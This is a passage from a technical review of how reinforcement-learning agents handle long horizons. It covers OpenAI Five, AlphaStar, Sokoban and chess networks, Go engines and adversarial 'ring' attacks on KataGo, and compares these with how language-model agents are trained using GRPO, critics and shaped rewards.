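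The abandoned attacks are better evidence of planning because the predictions tracked what individual heroes went on to do. But the arrival of defenders changes the situation as well as any plan, so the predictions could reflect either one. OpenAI could have tested this by altering a hidden state until the decoder predicted an attack on a different tower. If the heroes had then gone to that tower, the state would have been guiding their actions. Nobody has reported doing this with OpenAI Five.

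### Changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

This kind of experiment has succeeded with a smaller agent that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make a puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this recurrent agent, which had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Like OpenAI Five, it did not search and had no built-in model of the game's rules.

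Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. An agent has to form possible sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and choose its actions accordingly. OpenAI Five's decoders provide evidence mainly about the first condition and a few suggestive cases of the second, but they do not test the third.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from the agent's internal state, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square of the board and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes could also predict "never", so a full set of predictions described the rest of the puzzle. Linear probes are simpler than OpenAI's decoders and can do little calculation of their own. These probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw board, and their predictions, when drawn on the board, formed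 connected routes from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 puzzles, and the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate during the wait. In some puzzles, the route the probes predicted first ran straight to a target, then changed to a longer one when the short route was blocked. The agent appeared to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

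To test whether the routes guided the agent, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles with a short and a long path to the area with the boxes. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the internal state along the short path, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long path and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which of the three layers they changed. Random patterns of similar size worked in about 30%. In another 200 puzzles, they tried to steer a box along a longer route. This worked in 56%, 73% and 81% of attempts in the three layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random patterns.

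The agent's other long-range abilities appeared at the same time as these representations. Among the copies of the agent that Bush and colleagues saved during its first 50 million training steps, those whose routes were easier to read from their internal states also gained more from extra thinking time.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined an agent with the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. Its internal state has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square meant that a box or the agent would move in a particular direction from there. Some of these path channels predicted moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others predicted later moves, through the end of the puzzle. If two boxes were going to cross the same square in different directions,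 a long-term channel stored the second move until the first was over.

They then erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of puzzles the agent solved fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%. Erasing a random set of 37 path channels reduced it by 41%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. The researchers also found the weights that extend a route by one square at a time. When they multiplied these weights by 1.4, the agent solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

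These results meet all three conditions and show that reinforcement learning without search can produce planning, but not that it did so in OpenAI Five. Sokoban has no opponent, no chance and no hidden information, so a plan made at the start can work to the end. The agent's network is also laid out to match the board, and it runs three rounds of calculation before each move. Bush and colleagues report smaller tests with a different type of network and with a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

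### Looking ahead in chess networks

In chess, a good move often depends on the opponent's reply. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that works similarly to AlphaZero. They removed its search and tested only the policy network, which takes in the board and suggests a move in a single pass.

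The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved but a weaker version did not, each with a single winning line. The player makes the first and third moves of that line, and the opponent makes the second. The network keeps separate information for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace the information on one square with that from a slightly altered position.

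Altering the network's internal state at the square where the third move would land reduced its preference for the right first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. This effect was over three times as large as the biggest effect from any of the 61 squares not involved in the moves or the alteration. One part of the network often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this connection reduced the preference by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple probe could read the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

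Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer lines. The network also used information about the fifth move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move, which is the player's fourth, seemed to be near the network's limit. The probe's accuracy there was low but still higher than for an untrained network. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it had evaluated both.

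A network can represent the right move without playing it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reads Leela's top-ranked move after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, about 46% of which ended in checkmate, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer but Leela's final output was a different move. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, where a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

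The later layers of the network seemed to favor safe moves, while most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the internal state late in the network to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 72% of the puzzles it had lost in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 newly solved and 129 newly failed. The training objective did not cause these failures, since the search that produced the training data would have put about 93% of its search effort into the winning move.

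In OpenAI Five, too, a decoder might extract an accurate prediction from the hidden state that doesn't affect the agent's play, or fail to extract one that does. Only changing the hidden state and observing the play would show which predictions the policy uses.

Researchers have also probed AlphaZero, but for its knowledge of the current position. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes how McGrath and colleagues used simple probes to find where in AlphaZero's network a human chess concept appears and when in training it arises. The "bishop pair", the advantage of having both bishops, was clearest in the middle to late layers and only late in training. Having both bishops might help a player for 30 moves, so a network that values them can play well over the long term without predicting any particular move. OpenAI Five's hidden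 state might support its long-term play in the same way.

| Network | What researchers read | How far ahead | Did they change the internal state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Attacks on buildings | 30 to 90 seconds, or 225 to 675 decisions | No |
| OpenAI Five | Winner of the match | To the end, up to about 45 minutes | No |
| Sokoban agents | Paths of the boxes and the player | To the end of the puzzle | Yes |
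| Leela Chess Zero | Moves in a winning line | Third move reliably, seventh move weakly | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Chess concepts | Current position only | No |

These prediction distances are not directly comparable, because most single decisions in Dota 2 matter far less than a chess move. Even so, OpenAI Five made the longest predictions, and nobody tested whether it acted on them. The strongest evidence that a network acts on its predictions comes from short or fully visible tasks.

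### How accurate are Go value networks?

A Go engine's value network makes the same kind of prediction as OpenAI Five's win predictor. To check its accuracy, researchers would have to compare its estimates with results separately for each stage of the game. The estimates run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If an accurate network gives many positions at move 50 a value of 0.4, the player to move should win about 70% of them.

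An average error cannot replace this check. With results labelled +1 and −1, a perfectly calibrated estimate v has an expected squared error of

1 − v²

In an even opening, v is 0 and the expected error is 1. When one player has a 95% chance of winning, v is 0.9 and the expected error is 0.19. The error therefore falls as the result becomes clearer, even if the network is equally well calibrated throughout the game. DeepMind reported an error of 0.234 for AlphaGo's value network, averaged over positions from different stages, so a network could reach that figure while being overconfident in openings and too cautious near the end.

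Comparing two positions is an easier test than calibration. Leela's network has a value output as well as a policy, and Sandmann and colleagues checked the value output on the puzzles in which the final layers had rejected the winning move. In 97% of them, it gave a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy chose. Search helps because an engine that evaluates both positions can correct the policy's mistake. The result does not show whether the network wins 70% of the positions it values at 70%.

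## Matches against people and against opponents built to find weaknesses

The agents learned their value estimates by playing against themselves and closely related agents. Matches against people test how well the resulting play works against opponents who behave differently, and professional players' comments give impressions of the agents' play. Researchers later set a harder test by training programs solely to beat KataGo.

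### OpenAI Five's style of play

In June 2018, OpenAI took its agent's preference for towers over gold as a sign of long-range optimization. It also listed other habits that look far-sighted. The agent repeatedly gave up its safe lane, where its own heroes could collect gold with the least danger, to control the enemy's safe lane. Professional teams had adopted this strategy only in the previous few years, and the commentator Blitz said he had needed eight years of play to learn it. The agent also gave early gold and experience to support heroes, who usually have the lowest priority for both. This second habit is weaker evidence of foresight because it made the team's strength peak sooner.

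Berner and colleagues describe how OpenAI Five's style changed over its ten-month training run. Early on, it sought large group fights instead of building up resources. It often won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but if its opponents avoided fighting, it fell far behind, could not recover, and lost matches that often lasted over 45 minutes. By the end of the run, it concentrated gold on its strongest heroes, as human players do. It pressed hard when it was well ahead, and avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind.

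Growing skill on both sides could have moved OpenAI Five away from early fights even without the increase in its discount horizon H, which OpenAI raised from 60 to 840 seconds over the same period. AlphaStar went through a similar change early in training, although the version that Vinyals and colleagues describe learned from the results of its games without discounting them. DeepMind reported that the first agents in its league favoured risky early attacks, and that later ones abandoned these for stronger economies, for example by building more workers than usual. Risky attacks work well against opponents who defend badly, and an agent that can't yet use a lead in resources has little reason to build one.

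OpenAI Five's caution when behind could have two explanations. Avoiding fights gives a losing team time to recover, but it also postpones defeat, which a discounted objective rewards even when this lowers the chance of winning. Observers who see the team retreat and collect gold cannot tell which of these led it to learn the habit.

Berner and colleagues noticed that the final agent used consumable items and abilities with long cooldowns (recharge times) more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. The final horizon, H = 840 seconds, gives the agent little reason to hurry. If an ability could bring the same reward now or in a fight two minutes later, the later reward would keep 87% of its weight, or 78% if it is a shaped reward that also shrinks with match time. At H = 60 seconds, it would keep about 14%. The habit might have survived from the start of training,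 when the horizon was short. It might also be good play, since an ability saved for ten minutes could have recharged several times.

Fast reactions could also explain much of this style. OpenAI gave the average reaction time as 80 milliseconds in June 2018, and Berner and colleagues reported 217 milliseconds for the final agent. A typical person's visual reaction time is about 250 milliseconds. The agent also received the position and health of every visible unit at each step, while a person has to move the view around the map and click to check them. A team with these advantages should win most fights between otherwise equal teams, so it should seek fights whatever its discount horizon. They could also explain the agent's success in attacking with badly wounded heroes, which people are less willing to risk.

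The shaped reward also gives the agents credit for destroying towers and for the gold from kills, and Berner and colleagues say it probably influenced the style of play. OpenAI could have compared how often the agents in its longer-horizon experiment fought, farmed or saved abilities to separate these causes.

### OpenAI Five's results against people

OpenAI Five lost its two matches at The International in August 2018, to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and to a team of Chinese veterans. Eight months later it beat OG. OpenAI attributed the difference to eight times more training computation. The agent had played the equivalent of about 10,000 years of Dota 2 by The International and about 45,000 by the match with OG. The later version won 99.9% of its games against the earlier one. OpenAI had also doubled the size of the recurrent network on August 26, 2018, days after the defeats, and it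 lengthened the discount horizon at some point in the run. These results therefore don't isolate how much of the improvement came from valuing distant rewards.

Beating one team twice is also weak evidence of how an agent copes with unusual opponents. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could exploit its earlier one-against-one agent, so it opened OpenAI Five to the public from April 18 to 21, 2019, to see whether people could find similar weaknesses. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that OpenAI Five won 7,215 (99.4%). In 3,140 of those wins, the human team had abandoned the game, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Without these games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 (99.0%). Most people who abandoned a game were probably losing, so the lower figure likely understates the agent's win rate slightly.

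Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 victories over OpenAI Five, so at least one team won more than once. Repeated wins matter more than the overall win rate for the question OpenAI was asking, because a single win might come from luck, while a team that wins repeatedly has probably found a strategy the agent handles badly. People had only four days to discover such strategies and pass them on.

OpenAI also let people play on the same team as the agent. OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, and OpenAI was surprised at how well the mixed teams worked. Testers said they felt supported, and one described a hero that gave up its life for hers. This suggests that the agent's play did not depend entirely on having teammates that played the way it did, but OpenAI reported only the testers' impressions, not win rates.

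### AlphaStar against professionals

Before its 5–0 win over MaNa, AlphaStar had beaten another professional, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, by the same score. According to DeepMind, the program drew a different agent for each game from the best mixture of agents in the league. A professional therefore could not use what he had learned about one agent against the next.

Those agents received information about all visible units on the map at once. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. After seven days of training, this version had an internal DeepMind rating almost as high as the original's and well above DeepMind's estimates for both professionals, but MaNa beat it in an exhibition match in January 2019.

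MaNa won by repeatedly flying a transport with a few strong ground units into AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar turned its main army around to defend, and the transport picked up its units and left before the army arrived. This stalled AlphaStar's attack and gave MaNa time to build an army suited to beating AlphaStar's. A strong human player would normally have left a few units at home or built aircraft to shoot down the transport.

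Sending the army back was a reasonable response to each raid, but together the raids led to AlphaStar's defeat. This looks like a failure to account for a distant consequence. However, it was a single match, and the agent had trained for half as long as DeepMind had run the earlier league. The clearest conclusion is that a high rating against other agents did not guarantee a sensible response to a tactic AlphaStar had not learned to handle by playing them.

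DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals by making better decisions, not faster ones. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute against MaNa's 390, and it took about 350 milliseconds to respond to what it observed. DeepMind later added that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either professional's. The average does not show these bursts, which matter most in the middle of a battle.

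The October 2019 version of AlphaStar saw the game through the camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind reported that it reached Grandmaster, the top league on the official game server, with all three races. TLO found it "very skilled at assessing its strategic position" and praised its decisions about when to fight or withdraw. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional, said its strategies were entirely its own. MaNa enjoyed its games but could still spot weaknesses.

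TLO's comment is the closest of these to a statement about long-range judgement. Choosing when to fight requires estimating who will come out ahead, but much of that estimate concerns the next half minute, such as which army is larger and better placed. TLO had also helped DeepMind set the limits on AlphaStar's actions, so he was not an entirely independent judge. AlphaStar played its ranked games anonymously, which gave opponents little chance to prepare for it. Its ranking therefore reflects results against unprepared players, a much easier test than facing people looking for its weaknesses.

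### Go engines when ahead and behind

Go engines give explicit estimates of their chance of winning, which observers can compare with the results. During AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, commentators noticed slack moves that gave up a few points while AlphaGo was ahead, and some took them for mistakes. AlphaGo's reward was undiscounted and depended only on winning, so such moves carried no penalty if it still won, and they could even be the best choice if they simplified the position. AlphaGo's half-point win in a 2017 game against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, therefore doesn't show that the game was close. A win-probability estimate predicts who will win, so neither the margin nor the style of play is good evidence of its accuracy.

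AlphaGo won the match against Lee 4–1. In the fourth game, it was ahead when Lee placed a stone in the middle of its territory at move 78. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had given this move a probability of about one in 10,000, so its search had covered little of what could follow. AlphaGo then made a mistake at move 79 that left it losing. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that the value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% after the mistake, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

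After the estimate fell, AlphaGo played several moves that commentators considered plainly bad, including threats that Lee could easily answer, and it later resigned. A likely reason is that AlphaGo's search also used the results of quick simulated games, in which a much weaker policy chose the moves for both sides. If that policy sometimes overlooks the right answer to a threat, the search can overestimate the threat's chance of winning. When every sound move probably loses, even a small overestimate can lead the search to choose the threat.

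KataGo behaves differently when it is behind. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone handicap, which let him start with two stones on the board. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes Shin as saying that KataGo "doesn't take desperate risks" even when behind, which seemed to him to be its weakness. The small bonus for points in KataGo's objective may explain this. When every move leaves about a 1% chance of winning, the bonus has more influence on which move KataGo chooses, and it favours solid moves that narrow the gap. The second game fits this explanation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes KataGo steadily reducing Shin's initial lead of about 18 points over nearly five hours without overtaking him. Shin won by 4.5 points.

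KataGo's search also assumes an opponent who plays about as well as its own network. It therefore gives a low estimate to a complicated attack that KataGo would answer correctly but a person might get wrong. An engine built to beat Shin in particular would need a model of how Shin makes mistakes.

The same assumption affects how we should read the win probabilities in this match. AI analysis gave Shin a 99% chance of winning before the third game, and his estimate never fell below 95% on the way to an 11.5-point win. His estimate had also passed 99% in the first game, but then one error in a corner let KataGo take control, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. If Shin's chance had been 99% in each game, he would have had only about a 3% chance of losing at least one of the three. Three games are too few to prove that the estimates were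 too high for him. But the estimates assume that an engine is playing Black, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In all of these matches, people played more or less ordinary Go. Another kind of test looks for positions where an engine's estimates are wrong. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a neural network to find such positions in games against KataGo. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

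The training resembled KataGo's own self-play, with two changes. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. Its search predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network instead of its own. The attacker started from random parameters and would have lost every game against the full engine, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved to stronger versions and then to versions that searched more.

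The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo would pass while a few stray attacking stones remained in its territory. Under the rules for computer Go, those stones cancelled KataGo's points there, so the attacker could pass too and win. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

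The researchers trained another attacker against the corrected engine, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's stones from the outside, so that they form a ring caught between two enemy groups. In Go, a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring, and the attacker captures it.

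Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions an engine examines before a move. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a level Wang and colleagues consider already much stronger than any person. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used one million visits and 72% of another 50 when KataGo used ten million. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

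In these games, KataGo's value network typically gave KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the attacker captured the ring. In games the attacker won, KataGo's prediction error stayed high until about 40 to 50 moves from the end. The usual measure of this error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A prediction of 50% gives an error of 0.69 whoever wins, while a prediction of 99% for the loser gives 4.6. In some games KataGo's estimate also swung back and forth before it settled on a loss. The attacker's own estimates moved more slowly and were less confident.

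This failure is worse than AlphaGo's in the fourth game against Lee, but a short horizon did not cause it. KataGo was trained without discounting the result, and its value estimates in normal games are good enough to make it stronger than any person. In the ring positions, its estimates were wrong even when the capture was a single move away. The network had learned from self-play to judge how safe groups of stones are, but such rings were rare in those games, and its judgments were wrong when they appeared.

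KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested a more specific cause. Such networks pass information between neighbouring points on the board, and they may have learned a local rule for evaluating whether a group is safe. That rule could fail on a ring, for example by counting the same safe points twice as it follows the stones around the loop. Wang and colleagues also looked for the problem inside the network by comparing two positions that differed by one stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The network's internal activity was similar up to its 25th layer and clearly different in a few channels of the 26th. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels, which suggests that they are involved in evaluating rings.

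A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these attacks, suggested that they may delay the collapse by so many moves that the network, which evaluates a position in a single pass, misses the danger. This idea fits the fact that search helps, but it does not fit well with the late collapse of the estimates, because a network limited only by distance should recognize the danger as it approaches.

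Other Go engines had the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, far more than such a poor player would win by ordinary means. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, used it to win over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player needed a two-stone advantage to beat KataGo at normal Go.

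### Attempts to repair KataGo

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker won steadily fewer of its games, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 against a new KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the improved engine, using about half as much computation as in its original training. The retrained attacker won 47% of its games against the improved engine at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the ring.

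Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against the same method of attack. The first was Wu's, which by then had gone on for more than twice as long and included more positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. In the defensive half of each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points of the board directly. If Wu was right that the network's local design caused the weakness, the transformer might not have it.

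New attackers beat all three defences. One result in the table, for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work.

| Engine under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
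| KataGo, May 2023 | Original attacker, trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another new ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
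| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows do not form a trend. Most of the successful attacks still used rings, which varied in size, position or the stones inside. People find these differences slight and can defend against all the variations equally well. KataGo had learned to defend against the rings in its training but had not learned a general rule.

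After each defensive half-round of the nine rounds, KataGo soon won over 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it had just trained with, and it could usually beat all the previous attackers too. It rarely reached 100%, although the attacker's play was otherwise weak, and the next attacker then found another variation.

The transformer result suggests that the network's local design is not the only cause. The engine learned entirely from its own games and reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. Yet at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, even though that attacker had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An engine that plays only against itself faces an opponent of equal strength that judges positions the same way, so it may never learn that it misjudges rings.

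Another attacker exploited KataGo without using a ring. It set up a position in which KataGo let it capture two stones and then could not recapture, because a rule of Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained under the rule and received information about which moves the rule forbade. Giving up the stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman, but it did worse against more search.

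### Would more search or more training help?

More search helps KataGo resist these attacks. The original attacker's win rate fell from 97% to 72% as KataGo's search grew from 4,096 to ten million visits, and the new attacker in the nine-round experiment won almost no games at 4,096 visits. Search can correct a wrong estimate if it reaches a later position that the network evaluates correctly. But the same network evaluates the positions in between, and here it was often wrong until just before the capture. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes an engine harder to exploit but does not make it safe.

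Further ordinary training did not remove the weakness. By 2022, KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, and the ring attack still worked. The attack on the latest network did not transfer well to a much earlier one, which suggests that versions from different stages of training have different weaknesses. Self-play can therefore make an engine much stronger overall while leaving weaknesses in place or adding new ones.

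Training against attacks is more promising. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and attackers needed more to regain part of their success against a defended KataGo. Wang and colleagues thought that much more of this training might make attacks require too much computation to find. Tseng and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because the May 2024 network still lost more than half of its games to a new attacker at 65,536 visits. The last attacker in the nine-round experiment needed 26% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the separately trained one needed less than 5%, though it stopped improving against deeper search. The supply of attacks also limited the experiments, since finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. A faster way to produce varied attacks might make the defences more effective.

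Researchers might also change the opponents the engine trains against. Wang and colleagues suggest training a population of agents, as in AlphaStar's league, but they did not test whether this would prevent the ring attack. MaNa's comment in October 2019 suggests that the league had not removed all of AlphaStar's weaknesses, but nobody has reported a comparable attack on AlphaStar that would show how serious they were.

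Go players, including professionals, had played against KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the ring weakness until their program found it. OpenAI Five played the public for only four days before it retired from competition. It lost 42 of its 7,257 public games, which shows how often people beat it without special preparation, but a program trained to search for its mistakes might have found situations in which its value estimates were as wrong as KataGo's.

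## How language-model agents are trained differently

A language-model agent uses a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, to carry out a task in steps. The model issues a command, such as searching the web or running a program, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Developers now train these agents with reinforcement learning on tasks that would take a person hours or days. Like the game agents, they have to learn which early decisions led to a much later result, but they usually receive different rewards, assign credit differently and get far less repetition.

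*T1* (2026) describes a language-model agent that operates a computer by typing commands in a terminal. Its network has 122 billion parameters, over 750 times as many as OpenAI Five's. *TEV* (2026) describes two agents, TEV-27B and TEV-320B, trained from the open models Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash.

### Starting from human text

OpenAI Five began with random parameters and had to discover by trial and error that attacking towers is useful. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including program code and accounts of how people solved problems. According to *Environments as Scaffold* (2026), developers typically add a warm-up stage called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples.

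The T1 project measured how much each training stage contributed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the base model scored about 44%. Fine-tuning raised the score to 49%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 64%. On Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, where tasks need more sustained work, fine-tuning added 4.7 points of average reward and reinforcement learning added 4.3, for a final score of 27.9. Reinforcement learning produced almost three-quarters of the gain on the first benchmark but slightly less than half on the second. The two benchmarks use different scales, so this comparison is rough.

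A language-model agent's starting point resembles AlphaStar's more than OpenAI Five's. AlphaStar's reinforcement learning achieved little without human games to imitate, and an agent that typed random characters into a terminal would almost never finish a task. Human text also contains long-range structure. A model trained on text about many software projects has already learned something about the need to check the data before spending hours on an analysis, so it does not have to learn this from its own failures.

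### Decisions without a fixed pace

*Self-Credit* (2026) describes an episode as a series of turns in which the model writes out reasoning, takes an action and receives an observation, until it gives its answer in the last turn. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token is a separate choice. An episode of 100 turns with 500 tokens each would contain 50,000 choices, more than twice the number in a Dota 2 match. It would contain only about 100 actions that affect anything outside the model, fewer than the moves in a game of Go.

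Turns also vary in length. Reading a file takes a moment, while a turn that starts a long calculation may last hours, so a discount factor applied to each turn does not correspond to a fixed amount of time. A discount applied to each token would mainly penalize long reasoning. At a γ of 0.9997, which gave OpenAI's Dota 2 agent a half-life of five minutes, a reward 50,000 tokens away would keep about 0.00003% of its weight.

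### One grade at the end

Most developers avoid this problem by not discounting at all. In training on tasks whose results a program can check, the reward comes only at the end of an episode and γ is typically 1, according to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026). *StraTA* (2026) also uses γ = 1, because the environment usually provides only a final result. The objective is therefore closer to AlphaGo's than to OpenAI Five's. A success counts fully for every decision in the episode, but results after the episode don't count.

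The grade can also come from a judge that reads the agent's work. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that searches for information and writes a report. Each research task is one episode. When it ends, a judge scores the report against a list of criteria, and the training system turns the scores into a reward.

Many of these systems have no value function. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt, called a rollout, receives a score relative to the others:

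advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt spent 15 of its 60 turns on the wrong file, training makes those 15 turns more likely too. If such turns are more common in failures, training should eventually make them less likely, but that takes many attempts.

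OpenAI Five had a finer signal, because changes in its value estimate could provide thousands of separate pieces of feedback in one match. Group comparison also gives no signal when every attempt fails, because every attempt's advantage is then zero. If a model has a 1% chance of completing a task, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success.

Some developers have therefore kept a learned value function, or critic. T1's developers trained one in a run with a binary reward, and they regard the critic as that run's lasting contribution. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* cites an analysis that found a critic can detect harmful patterns, such as looping over the same step, and reduce the credit they receive. Training without a critic makes it harder to distinguish a good method from a lucky success that included bad habits. The report presents this as a particular concern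 for research tasks, which involve many sources and tool calls.

TEV's developers changed the reward instead. They built 1,170 task environments in seven domains, each with a way to measure partial progress, and used that progress to reward each step. OpenAI Five similarly received rewards for gold and towers, but TEV's rewards may be closer to the kind of shaping that cannot change which policy is best. Suppose a task has four checkpoints worth 0.25 each, and the reward for a step is the change in progress. An attempt that passes two checkpoints and then fails earns 0.5, while a final grade would give it 0, the same as an attempt that did nothing. If the agent later breaks its earlier work, it loses those points, whereas OpenAI Five's heroes kept the reward for gold they had spent.

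According to *TEV*, this shaping made some otherwise intractable tasks trainable. OpenAI similarly found that its Dota 2 agent rewarded only for winning learned much more slowly than agents with shaped rewards. In both settings, shaping carries the risk that an agent can improve on the measure of progress without getting better at the real task.

### Practice and simulation

OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, or roughly half a billion matches of average length. Every match was the same game, apart from rule changes and randomized conditions such as the choice of heroes. Running each of TEV's 1,170 environments a thousand times would produce about 1.2 million episodes, less than 1/400 as many, spread over very different tasks. TEV's developers name the supply of tasks as a main obstacle, since long tasks are hard to write and check. The game agents avoided this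 problem through self-play, which supplied new opponents.

Repetition also requires an environment that developers can copy and restart. Many terminal tasks meet this requirement, because each attempt can run in a fresh copy of the same computer system. Negotiating with a customer or launching a product does not, because the other people involved remember the previous attempt. Berner and colleagues included this condition when they hypothesized that their methods could solve any continuous zero-sum game between two teams "which can be simulated in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances".

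Running more copies in parallel produces more attempts, but it cannot shorten an attempt that has to wait for something in the real world. OpenAI Five trained for about 180 days and went through some 220,000 published versions. If every episode took a day and training used only finished episodes, the same period would allow 180 successive rounds of practice. Language-model agents may need far fewer rounds because they start with so much knowledge. One T1 run, for example, scored 59.9% on Terminal-Bench at iteration 70.

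| Point of comparison | OpenAI Five | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | Pretraining on human text, usually followed by fine-tuning on examples |
| Decisions per episode | About 20,000, one every 0.133 seconds | Turns of varying length, each made of many tokens |
| Reward | Shaped rewards throughout the match, plus winning | Usually one grade at the end; dense rewards in *TEV* and one run of *T1* |
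| Discount | Discount horizon raised from 60 to 840 seconds | Typically none |
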